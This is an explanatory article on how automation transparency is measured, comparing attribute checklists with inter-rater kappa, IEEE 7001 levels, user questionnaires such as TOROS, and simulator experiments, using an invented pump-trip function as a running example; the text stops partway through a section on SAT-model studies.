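# Measuring automation transparency: attribute checklists, replication tests and entropy

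## What automation transparency is and what can be measured

Automation transparency is how well the people who work with an automated system can see and understand its goals, workings, activities and effects. The term belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. Transparency matters most where a machine does the routine work and a person has to step in when something goes wrong, as in nuclear plant control rooms, airliner cockpits and partly self-driving cars.

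This literature defines automation broadly. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) define it as any function a machine performs that a person used to perform. This includes a relay that shuts a valve and an "agent", the usual word for software that senses its surroundings and pursues a goal with some independence. Both can lead to what the field calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice critical information and to intervene effectively when the automation fails. Showing the supervisor more of what the machine is doing might reduce this problem without giving up the automation.

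A designer who claims that one control-room display makes the automation more transparent than another needs a way to measure transparency. She can score the system against a list of things it should show. She can test whether a person, given the display, can replicate the system's behaviour. Or she can calculate how much the display reduces uncertainty about that behaviour. Each method assumes a view of what transparency is, and the literature is divided on that question.

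### Seeing into and seeing through

Human factors researchers mostly use "transparency" in the "seeing-into" sense. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, take it to mean that the operator can observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. For Van de Merwe and colleagues, it means that the operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next.

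Engineers in teleoperation, computer networks and mobile communications use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. In this "seeing-through" sense, automation is perfectly transparent when its user does not notice it at all. For example, a technician who moves a robot arm in another room should feel that she is handling the object herself. Short delays, good feedback and an immersive display help her forget the machinery in between.

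The same system can therefore be fully transparent in one sense and fully opaque in the other. Seeing-through design can be appropriate. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to expose electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction, but they class the hidden flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX as a seeing-through design that failed. They also expect that a radical seeing-into approach to advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators with information.

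In a 2019 report for the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme based in Norway, Skraaning, Jamieson and two other colleagues proposed calling seeing-into transparency "automation apparency" to end the confusion. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe repeated the proposal a year later and credited the word to Sheridan and Verplank, who had introduced it in a 1978 study of undersea teleoperators. The word has not replaced "transparency". Skraaning and colleagues still use "seeing-into transparency" through most of their 2020 report, and van de Merwe and colleagues say "apparent" would be the better adjective but return to "transparent". From here on, "transparency" without a qualifier means seeing-into transparency.

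Transparency in this sense comes in degrees. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three kinds of design: a glass box, which the operator can see into directly; a "translucent" box, which gives her useful but limited insight; and a black box, which shows her only inputs and outputs. They had in mind future plant systems too complex for any operator to understand fully, where she might at best get a simplified rationale for the system's decisions. They had found no framework for designing translucent automation, so for now the term mostly describes something designers might want.

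Transparency also differs from control and trust, though it is easily confused with both. An operator may see what the automation is doing but have no means of stopping it. She may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to what it discloses, such as a long record without failures, so a measure of trust is a poor substitute for a measure of transparency. Skraaning and colleagues object to the idea that transparency arose as an answer to the problem of trust.

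### How unsettled the definition is

Khalid, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Trustworthiness and Transparency in Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed the literature for a US nuclear industry that wants evidence before it invests in automation. They report that researchers in different domains disagree on what transparency and trustworthiness mean, so no method of evaluating transparency or improving trustworthiness is widely accepted. They also report that existing methods for improving transparency are context-specific, with no technical basis for applying a method from one setting to another. They propose working definitions of both terms for nuclear plants and illustrate them with an automated firewatch, an AI system that watches for fires.

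The claim that consensus is lacking deserves some caution, because the project's researchers held it before they did the review. *Probabilistic Validation and Risk Importance Ranking Methodology* (Mohaghegh, 2021), the abstract that set out the project's plan, already described the lack of consensus as a limitation to overcome and listed the fields concerned: nuclear power, transportation, information security, communication infrastructure, autonomous vehicles and explainable artificial intelligence.

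Other researchers' work does support the claim. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models within the seeing-into camp alone, all meant to guide researchers on what to disclose about automation, how, and when. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, named five things that the interface should make observable: responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. The 2020 review, from the same research group, added inner workings and performance to the list. The group explained in a footnote that it had updated its definition as it kept finding new expectations in the literature. Scoring the same display against both lists could therefore give two different results.

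The split between human factors and explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of learning systems understandable, matters more for measurement. Skraaning and colleagues observe that some explainable AI researchers mean by transparency roughly what human factors researchers mean. Others reserve the word for models that a person can interpret directly, as opposed to opaque models that need a separate explanation afterwards. In this narrower sense, transparency is a property of the model and does not depend on the display. Van de Merwe and colleagues instead treat transparency as a principle for designing the interface between person and machine, so two displays of the same automation can differ in transparency.

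The experiments come from a narrow range of settings. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 that met their criteria, of which 53% involved military tasks and 6% (one experiment) involved nuclear plants.

### Operators and their mental models

This information is for the operator, meaning anyone who supervises the automated system, uses it, or takes over from it. Control-room crews, airline pilots and drivers of partly automated cars are all operators. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, nuclear plant operators have for decades built their expertise by handling analogue controls and noticing cues such as vibration and sound. In advanced reactors, they may perform few manual actions during routine running, and will mostly monitor, diagnose and deal with exceptions through digital screens. With few physical cues left,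 they will depend on the displays for what they know about the plant.

How an operator uses a display depends on her mental model, which is her internal picture of how the system works. She uses it to predict what the system will do, and builds it from training, manuals, experience and the display itself. A mental model differs from situation awareness, which is her understanding of what is happening now and what will happen shortly, but she needs the model to gain that awareness. For example, a "pressure low" reading is of little use to an operator who doesn't know what the automation does when pressure is low.

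An operator's mental model of a system can be wrong for years without anybody finding out. If it is wrong only in rare circumstances, her predictions keep coming true and her confidence grows. This is one reason why operators' saying they understand a system is weak evidence that they do.

### An example: a pump that trips

A small invented system makes these distinctions easier to handle. An automatic function stops ("trips") a pump when the temperature is high, or when pressure and flow are both low. It has three inputs, each of which can only be yes or no:

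- T: is the temperature high?
- P: is the pressure low?
- F: is the flow low?

The rule is then to trip the pump if T is true, or if both P and F are true. The three yes/no inputs have eight possible combinations, and the pump trips in five of them.

| State | T: temperature high | P: pressure low | F: flow low | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | no | no | no | runs |
| 2 | no | no | yes | runs |
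| 3 | no | yes | no | runs |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | trips |
| 5 | yes | no | no | trips |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | trips |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | trips |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | trips |

The operator uses one of two displays. Display A has a line of text on the function's purpose, shows whether the temperature is high, and has a lamp that lights after a trip. Display B has all of this and also shows pressure, flow and the rule itself.

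The difference is easiest to see in State 4, where pressure and flow are both low while the temperature is normal. With Display A, the operator sees a normal temperature and then a lit lamp, with nothing to explain the trip. If her mental model was that the pump trips on high temperature, which is all that Display A would lead her to think, she may well suspect a fault in the function even though it worked as designed. With Display B, she can see why the pump tripped and could have predicted the trip, provided that she looked at the two extra signals and applied the rule correctly.

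The same function is behind both displays, and its rule is short enough for anyone to read. In the narrower sense used in explainable AI, the function would therefore count as transparent with either display. The table also does not show how often each state occurs. A real pump would spend almost all of its time in state 1, where both displays show nothing unusual and an operator can do her job without knowing the rule.

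### What a measure can take as evidence

Someone who wants to put a number on the difference between Display A and Display B has to decide what to look at.

An assessor can check what the system discloses. She uses a list of items (purpose, inputs, rule, current activity and so on) and marks which ones each display presents, or how well it presents them. These scores are attribute-based measures. They need no operators, and an assessor can produce them from drawings before the display exists. However, they show only that the information is available. An operator may never look at it, or may look and not understand it.

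She can instead measure what a person can do with the disclosure. She gives an operator Display A, takes him through the eight states, and asks each time whether the pump will trip. The more closely his answers match what the function does, the better he can replicate it, so scores of this kind are called replication measures. They come closer to what an operator needs in the control room, but they depend on the person as well as the display. An operator who learned the rule in training will do well with Display A because of that training.

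She can also measure how much uncertainty the information removes. Someone who has seen neither display is unsure whether the pump will trip. Display A reduces that uncertainty, and Display B gives enough information to remove it. Entropy, counted in bits, is information theory's measure of average uncertainty, and a family of information-based measures uses the drop in entropy after a person reads the display. The calculation requires no test subjects and no judgement about how many points a checklist item deserves. It does require probabilities for the eight states, and in its simplest form it assumes that the reader draws every inference the display permits.

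The evidence can conflict. If Display B printed its rule as a page of dense program code, an assessor would still tick "rule" on her list and the calculation would count the rule as fully known, but an operator with ten seconds to decide might learn nothing from it.

The debate about how to define trustworthiness partly resembles the one about transparency. In *Evaluation of Automation Trustworthiness in Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion paper to the nuclear review, Khalid, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) describe two common approaches. One compares the automation's output with actual observations, but this requires a large number of observations, which the nuclear industry does not always have. The other uses a set of attributes, such as reliability and accuracy, but it can be unclear whether the set is complete and contains the right attributes. They propose using uncertainty instead, and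 define trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that the system can function as expected. They mean an analyst's uncertainty about whether the automation's output is right, whereas transparency concerns an operator's uncertainty about what the automation is doing and will do. For example, a pump function with a faulty temperature sensor deserves little trust, but an operator using Display B could still predict its behaviour entirely from the signals the function receives.

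### Reliability and validity

Like any measure, a measure of transparency has to be reliable and valid. It is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions, whether by the same assessor a week later, by another assessor with the same list, or with another group of comparable operators. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Counting the words on a display would be very reliable, since any two people who count carefully get the same number. But it would have hardly any validity as a measure of transparency, because a designer could raise the score by adding text that nobody needs.

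Unreliability undermines validity. If two assessors give Display A very different scores, at least one of them is not measuring its transparency, and the scores alone don't show which. A similar problem has occurred in display design. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers who built displays from the SAT model (Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency), the dominant list of what an agent should show, put the same kind of content at different levels. Experiments on such displays cannot easily confirm or refute the model, because it is unclear whether they all tested the same thing.

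Validity also depends on who needs to understand the system. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that treats transparency as a measurable, testable property and addresses five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. An investigator who arrives the day after a trip needs a record rather than a live pressure reading, and neither display of the pump function keeps one. A score that is valid for the operator may therefore mean little for the investigator.

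Experts still disagree about how much can be established without testing a system with operators. The draft standard defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check a system against. Skraaning and colleagues, writing about nuclear control rooms a year earlier, held that realistic testing of a design is necessary and that no known analytical method could replace it. If they are right, a checklist score or an entropy calculation is at best a prediction of how well operators will perform with a display, and it needs to be checked against what they actually do.

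## Scoring a system against a list of attributes

Producing an attribute-based score takes five steps:

1. The assessor chooses a list of attributes, such as the system's goals, its rule and its current activity.
2. She writes down what a display must show to meet each item.
3. Two or more raters examine the display separately and score every item, either yes or no or on a scale.
4. She gives each item a weight and adds up the scores.
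5. She compares the raters' answers. If they differ a lot, she rewrites the criteria and has the raters score the display again.

For yes/no items, let x be 1 if the display meets an item and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the item's weight. The score is the sum of the products w·x divided by the sum of the weights. It runs from 0 to 1, and with equal weights it is the fraction of items the display meets. Most of the difficulty is in the first two steps, because the calculation can't correct a poor list or a vague criterion.

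### The lists in use

One of the older lists comes from research on trust. In 2004 Lee and See identified three things on which people's trust in automation depends. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, summarise them as follows:

- Purpose is about whether people are using the automation as its designer intended.
- Process is about whether its algorithm suits the task.
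- Performance covers how reliable, predictable and capable it is.

In 2012 Lee used this account of trust to propose that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance, and the history of each. He recommended simplifying the display, for example into a single graphic, so that the extra information would not overwhelm them.

Chen and colleagues, mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, based the SAT model partly on this list. They also drew on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness and on a computer science framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considers when planning. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely it is to succeed or fail, and how uncertain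 these predictions are.

The word "level" suggests an order, as in Endsley's theory, where a person perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends them, then projects what comes next. Chen and colleagues, however, say that their levels are different aspects of transparency and that an operator may not need all three. Someone short of time might decide well enough from the agent's proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3) without seeing the reasoning (level 2). Scoring a system by counting levels therefore imposes an order that Chen and colleagues did not intend.

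Lyons's list, from 2013, was written with robots in mind and has a wider scope. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes its two halves. Robot-to-human transparency is what the robot conveys about itself and its surroundings, and Lyons divides it into four "models":

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it sets about its purpose.
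- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its tendency to make errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. An operator who knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, for example, can take over when the ground sensors fail.
- The environmental model covers what the robot senses around it, such as possible hostility or a shortage of time.

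Robot-of-human transparency is what the robot conveys about its awareness of the person. It includes a teamwork model of who is responsible for which task and a human state model of the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. A robot that detects fatigue in its operator might alert her and recommend taking on more of the work itself.

This half of the list does not suit simple automation well. The pump function has no information about its operator, so an assessor using Lyons's list has to decide whether "human state" is missing or irrelevant. If she counts it as missing, no ordinary safety function can get full marks. If she leaves it out, the pump and a robot that monitors its operator are no longer scored on the same scale.

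Some lists include attributes that fall outside transparency as this literature usually defines it. Chen and colleagues mention one with four items: observability, directability, adaptability and broadening. Directability means that operators can change the automation's assumptions and guide its problem solving, which is a form of control. A display could therefore score higher on this list because it has more buttons. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) includes headings for labour practices, consumer needs and environmental disclosures. A regulator or customer may want this information, but it doesn't help an operator deal with a stopped pump.

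The table below shows one way to sort information about the pump function under the four lists most relevant to operators. The last column uses the seven attributes from Skraaning and colleagues' definition of transparency.

| Information | Lee and See | SAT model | Lyons | Seven attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the function is for | purpose | level 1 | intentional | goals |
| A lamp showing that it has tripped the pump | no clear place | level 1 | task | activities, effects |
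| The rule for tripping | process | level 2 | analytical | inner workings |
| A record of past false trips | performance | level 3 at most, as a likelihood of failure | task | performance |
| A forecast of a trip in the next minute | no clear place | level 3 | no clear place | no clear place |
| Signs that the operator is tired | none | none | human state | none |

All four lists cover the purpose and the rule. They differ most in how they treat the future. Adding a forecast to the display would raise its SAT score but might not raise its score on the seven attributes, even though van de Merwe and colleagues count what the automation will do next as part of transparency.

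### Scoring the two pump displays

Suppose an assessor uses two raters, one strict and one lenient, to score Displays A and B on the seven attributes, with yes/no items and equal weights. The line of text on both displays reads "Stops the pump automatically to protect it from damage".

| Attribute | Display A, strict rater | Display A, lenient rater | Display B, both raters | What they look at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
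| Responsibilities | yes | yes | yes | the text: stopping the pump is the function's job |
| Capabilities | yes | yes | yes | the text: it can do so without the operator |
| Goals | yes | yes | yes | the text: protecting the pump |
| Activities | yes | yes | yes | the lamp: the function has acted |
| Inner workings | no | yes | yes | temperature only (A); all three signals and the rule (B) |
| Performance | no | no | no | neither display has a record of past trips |
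| Effects | yes | yes | yes | the lamp: the pump has stopped |
| **Total** | **5 of 7** | **6 of 7** | **6 of 7** | |

The raters disagree about one item, "inner workings", and its wording doesn't settle which of them is right. The lenient rater accepts the temperature reading because temperature is one of the function's inputs and the display shows it. The strict rater wants to see how the function turns its inputs into a decision.

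Six matching answers out of seven looks like good agreement, but two raters who both say yes most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For Display A, p_o is 6/7. The strict rater says yes to 5/7 of the items and the lenient rater to 6/7, so by chance both would say yes with probability 5/7 × 6/7 = 30/49 and both would say no with probability 2/7 × 1/7 = 2/49. The sum is p_e = 32/49, so kappa is (42/49 − 32/49) / (17/49) = 10/17, or about 0.59. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement.

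With so few items, kappa depends heavily on which answers are included. If the assessor drops "performance", an item on which the raters agree, kappa for Display A falls from 0.59 to exactly 0. The lenient rater has then said yes to every remaining item, so his answers don't show which items he would reject. If she keeps all seven items and pools the scores for both displays, the raters agree on 13 answers out of 14 and kappa rises to about 0.76. Their only disagreement, about the temperature reading, is the same in every case. An assessor who reports a kappa should also report which items the raters disagreed on.

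That one disagreement changes the result of the comparison. The strict rater puts Display B ahead, 6 to 5, while the lenient rater gives both displays 6. Yet only Display B lets an operator explain the trip in State 4, where pressure and flow are low but the temperature is normal.

### Why the scores fail to separate the displays

Part of the problem is that the choice of items is somewhat arbitrary. On Skraaning and Jamieson's shorter 2019 list, which lacks inner workings and performance, both displays score 5 of 5 no matter who rates them. Their scores differ only on an item the researchers added later.

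The items also overlap. One sentence of text earns each display three points, and one lamp earns two more. A designer could therefore score five out of seven while presenting very little information. The rule and its inputs, which take real work to present, are worth only one point.

Weighted scores depend on the same judgements as unweighted ones. If the assessor counts "inner workings" double because she thinks it matters most, the strict rater gives Display A 5/8 and Display B 7/8, so the gap between the displays widens. The lenient rater gives both 7/8. Giving an attribute extra weight increases the effect of the raters' judgements about it, including their mistakes. The assessor would also find it hard to justify double weight over triple weight without evidence about how operators use the display.

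The most serious fault is that a yes/no item equates the presence of an attribute with its quality. If a rater accepts the temperature reading, Display A gets the same tick for showing one input as Display B gets for showing three inputs and the rule.

Researchers who know their list well also apply it inconsistently. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies within single displays built on the SAT model, and even between displays from the facility that had developed the model. Bhaskara and others had independently noticed the same problem. Without further guidance, outside raters will probably do no better.

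### Anchored levels, training and required items

The assessor can replace a vague yes/no item with levels, each anchored to something a rater can point to. For the pump's inner workings, she might write:

- 0: the display shows none of the inputs to the trip decision.
- 1: it shows some of the inputs.
- 2: it shows all of the inputs.
- 3: it shows all of the inputs and the rule that combines them.

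Display A then scores 1 and Display B scores 3, which leaves the strict and lenient raters little to disagree about. The lenient rater can still give the temperature reading some credit, but less than the rule. Writing such levels takes more work than writing "inner workings", and the assessor has to know the system well enough to say what its inputs are. If the system learned its behaviour from data, she may be unable to write level 3.

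She can also train the raters by having them score a few practice displays and discuss their disagreements until they interpret the criteria the same way. This improves reliability but may not improve validity. If the raters agree in training that a temperature reading counts as inner workings, both will give each display 6 of 7. Their kappa will be a perfect 1, but the measure will no longer distinguish the displays.

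In an ordinary sum, a display can make up for a missing rule by doing well elsewhere. Required items prevent this. If the assessor decides that an operator must be able to see why the pump tripped, she can fail any display below level 3 on inner workings, whatever its total. A required item is safer than a large weight, because enough ticks elsewhere can still make up for a low score on a heavily weighted item. Someone still has to choose the required items, and the best basis is situations like State 4, in which an operator without the information would go wrong.

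### IEEE 7001

The most developed set of anchored levels is in IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield and colleagues described the draft, and IEEE published the final version in March 2022. The standard covers physical robots and software such as chatbots and medical diagnosis systems, whether or not they use machine learning.

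The draft defined transparency as a transfer of information from the system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a meaningful form. Unlike the usual human factors definition, this one counts information from the designers, so a good manual can raise a system's level even if its display stays the same.

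For each of its five stakeholder groups, the standard has a scale from 0, no transparency, to 5. At each level there is a requirement, and the assessor decides only whether the system demonstrably meets it. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of these scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | a manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
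| 2 | an interactive version of the manual, as a visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | a function that explains the robot's previous action on request | a log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if…?" questions | a log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
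| 5 | not defined | tools that help investigators visualise the log |

A later draft, from August 2021, filled the gap at user level 5. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording for that level as a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context.

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. Because the users' levels are not cumulative, an assessment lists all the levels a system meets instead of only the highest. For example, a designer may offer the simulation of level 2 without the plain manual of level 1. The working group wrote level 1 to match what well-designed systems already had or could easily add, and made the higher levels progressively harder. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered user levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

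A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that saying only that a system complies would be misleading, and ask for its level in every group. They leave the choice of target levels to an ethical risk assessment. A safety-critical system would usually need higher levels than a music recommender, but the standard sets no separate minimum for either.

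Two fictional products illustrate the procedure. The first is RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. An assessor gives it levels 1 and 2 for users, because it comes with a manual for parents and an interactive online guide. It gets level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes, and level 2 for safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The second is a hospital cleaning robot, whose manufacturer uses the same scales to write a specification before building it. The specification goes no higher than level 3 for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so a log of the reasons for its decisions would add little. The requirement that manufacturers justify the levels they leave out is probably one of the more useful parts of the standard. Neither example shows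 whether two assessors of a real product would agree.

It would be hard to distinguish the two pump displays using the standard. The manual would be much the same with either one, so both would reach level 1 for users. Neither keeps a record, so both would get 0 for accident investigators. An assessor might give Display B level 3 for users because the operator can work out from it why the pump tripped, but the display has no function that explains an action, so raters would again disagree about what counts as an explanation. The standard is meant to assess a whole product with its documentation and records, so it is poorly suited to choosing between two displays.

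The working group ran into some of these difficulties itself. Its members discussed whether a raw log is enough or whether the system must put the information into context, which could introduce errors or bias. They sometimes found it hard to foresee why a particular group would want transparency, and therefore what the standard should require. Winfield and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a model, so a system could reach a higher level and leave its users worse off.

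Schor and colleagues tried out the user levels on designers, one of the groups IEEE wrote the standard for. Between September and December 2021, they surveyed designers about their experience with transparency, then interviewed designers about the draft's definitions and recommendations. The designers thought transparency was important and hard to implement. They welcomed help with it, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. Their doubts don't invalidate the levels, but do suggest that a higher level is not always the better design for a given user.

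### Ratings by users

The methods so far rely on experts, who judge what the system discloses by inspecting its display or reading a written description of it. An assessor can also ask users how transparent they find the system, but their ratings reflect how well they think they understand it. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse because both may come from a list of items scored with numbers.

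Many researchers have used trust ratings instead, although these are a poor substitute. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists user trust as a common way to assess the transparency of a system's outcomes, usually by asking people how much they trust its results.

In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) set out to replace such substitutes and one-off questions with a tested questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). They began with 64 statements, divided evenly among four aspects of transparency. Legibility covered what the robot is doing, explainability why it is doing it, and predictability what it will do next. The fourth aspect, which they called meta-understanding, was how far the other three help a person build a mental model of the robot.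 People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

In their first experiment, 322 people recruited online each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of low and high legibility, explainability and predictability in the robot. The researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together. They removed statements that fitted no group clearly, and then those that nearly duplicated others.

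This left 26 statements in three groups, or factors, instead of the expected four. Meta-understanding had mostly merged with legibility, and the researchers named the merged factor "illegibility" because eight of its ten statements describe a failure to understand, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me". The other factors were explainability, with seven statements, and predictability, with nine. A reviewer suspected that illegibility might only reflect negative wording. The researchers tested a model that split the statements into positively and negatively worded ones, and it fitted the data poorly.

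In the second experiment, which added German and Italian translations of the scale, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, behaving either transparently or not. The three-factor structure fit the data reasonably well in English and Italian and less well in German. On one common index of fit, where values above 0.90 are acceptable, the English version scored 0.930, the Italian 0.943 and the German 0.890.

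Reliability was high, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.92 and 0.95 for every factor in every language. Alpha measures how closely the statements within a factor go together, so a high value means that a person who agrees with one statement about predictability tends to agree with the others. It does not measure agreement between raters, which was the kind of reliability assessed for the pump displays, or whether the same person would give the same ratings a week later.

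The evidence on validity is more mixed. People who saw the transparent robot gave it an overall rating about two standard deviations higher than people who saw the opaque one, so the scale clearly responds to transparency. But the individual factors do not isolate the attributes they are named after. In the first experiment, making the robot explain itself better had a larger effect on the illegibility ratings than making it more legible did, and a larger effect on the predictability ratings than making it more predictable did. A low score on one factor is therefore an unreliable guide to what a designer should fix.

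Angelopoulos and colleagues also checked the scale against trust and acceptance, because there was no existing transparency scale to compare it with. Ratings of transparency and of trust in the robot's performance had a correlation of 0.68 in English but only 0.32 in Italian. The ratings would be correlated if transparency affects trust, as the researchers assume, but also if people who like a robot rate it highly on everything. Asking participants to predict the robot's next move and comparing their success with their ratings would have been a stronger check. The participants also only watched the robot and never worked with it, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

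The researchers advise reporting three scores and treating an overall average with caution, because a model with a single overall factor fitted poorly. Average scores are also not strictly comparable across the three language groups, because people in each group may use the rating scale differently. For example, German speakers rated the robot slightly more transparent than English speakers did, which may reflect the wording rather than a difference in what they understood.

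A deeper limitation of user ratings is that users may not feel a lack of transparency even when they don't understand what a technology is doing (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026). A pump operator who has used Display A for years, and has only ever seen trips at high temperature, would probably agree strongly that the function's behaviour is predictable. His rating would drop only after he had met State 4. An expert who knew the rule would have marked Display A down from the start, if her criteria required the rule. But an expert may not notice that operators find the display she prefers baffling, and their ratings would show this at once.

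### Scoring developers: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Checklists can also apply to companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani and other academic researchers first published in 2023, scores the developers of foundation models, large AI models that many other products depend on. Its 100 yes/no indicators, worth one point each, cover topics such as the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The scorers look at what a developer has disclosed, and developers can respond before the scores become final.

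The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. The researchers revised the indicators and changed the set of companies between the two editions. Some of the fall may come from the new indicators, just as Display A's score depends on whether the list of attributes includes "inner workings".

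The index measures what developers disclose, not how well operators understand a system. A company could get full marks for disclosing its training data sources, yet an operator using a product built on its model might still not know why the product had just raised an alarm. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* finds that transparency frameworks by Bommasani's group and by Fehr and colleagues mainly offer high-level questions, and calls for more quantifiable metrics and benchmarks. It adds that different stakeholders need different explanations at different stages of a system's development and use. A hundred indicators about a developer's conduct may serve regulators and business customers well, but an operator needs items about the system she is using and the decision she has to make.

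## Whether attribute levels predict how operators perform

If a display that covers more of the attribute checklist is more transparent, its operators should understand the automation better and make better decisions about it. Each added level should help, or at least do no harm. Researchers test these predictions by building several versions of a display, each showing more about the automation than the one before, and comparing how people perform with them.

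### Experiments in nuclear plant simulators

Some of the most realistic tests are the three experiments Skraaning and Jamieson reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Licensed operating crews worked in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant. In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components and included interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and automatic protections much like the pump function. In the third, the automation carried out plant-wide operating procedures.

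Van de Merwe and colleagues report that, in the first two experiments, the transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. Operators also received spoken feedback and could open dedicated displays to follow controllers and programs in detail. With this information, they responded faster to minor and major upsets, noticed more process deviations, and found the work less complex. They also reached goals more successfully, such as completing every step of a start-up.

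The kind of information seems to have mattered as well as the amount. In the first experiment, the system identified the failed equipment but not the cause, and operators' ratings of their own situation awareness did not improve. In the second, the ratings improved when the spoken feedback also gave the cause. These ratings came from the SART questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The faster responses are therefore better evidence that the displays helped.

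In the third experiment, the automation took the plant through a cold start-up while the crew monitored it and stepped in after interruptions. Operators using the less transparent version had to work out what the automation was doing from the plant's readings, while the more transparent version added two displays that listed the current step, alerts, planned actions and past activity. The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, help operators reach their goals or change their workload. Operators who had them noticed fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

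An attribute score would not have predicted this result, because the extra displays covered the automation's activities in detail and most raters would have scored the version with them higher. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from component-level automation to agents.

The experiments do not isolate the reason, because the type of automation, the operators' job and the position of the information all changed between the second and third. In the first two experiments, much of the information was beside the component it described, while in the third it was on separate screens that may have drawn attention away from the plant. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 simulator experiment as demonstrating that seeing-into displays can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

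### What the SAT experiments added to their displays

The prediction is most explicit in the SAT model because the model sorts information into levels that a designer can add one at a time. The five studies Bhaskara reviewed all started with basic information, such as a proposed plan or a robot's status. The table shows what the experimenters then added, in order.

| Study | Participant's task | First addition | Second addition | Third addition |
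|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | choose between two plans for unmanned vehicles | the agent's reasoning | its uncertainty | none |
| Stowers and colleagues | choose between two plans for unmanned vehicles | the agent's reasoning | projected success of each plan | its uncertainty |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | monitor a robot that travels with a squad | the agent's reasoning | predicted outcomes | its uncertainty |
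| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | choose routes for a team of soldiers | the agent's reasoning | predicted use of resources | none |
| Wright and colleagues, 2016 | reroute a convoy | the agent's reasoning | the time of the report behind the advice | none |

The first addition is much the same in every study, but the kind of information in the second varies. In Mercado's study, for example, it was a warning that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, and in the convoy study it was the age of a report. Two displays can therefore both be labeled "high transparency" because of entirely different information.

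Researchers disagree on which experiments test the SAT model. Bhaskara counts only the first three studies in the table as based on it, while Skraaning and colleagues also include Wright's work among the attempts to validate it. They think researchers have to verify that displays express the model's levels consistently before using operators' performance to validate the model.

### What each addition did

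Mercado's study gives the clearest numbers. An agent recommended one of two plans, and participants had to accept it or choose the other. Bhaskara reports the rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the basic one. Subtracting the gains gives the basic display's rates.

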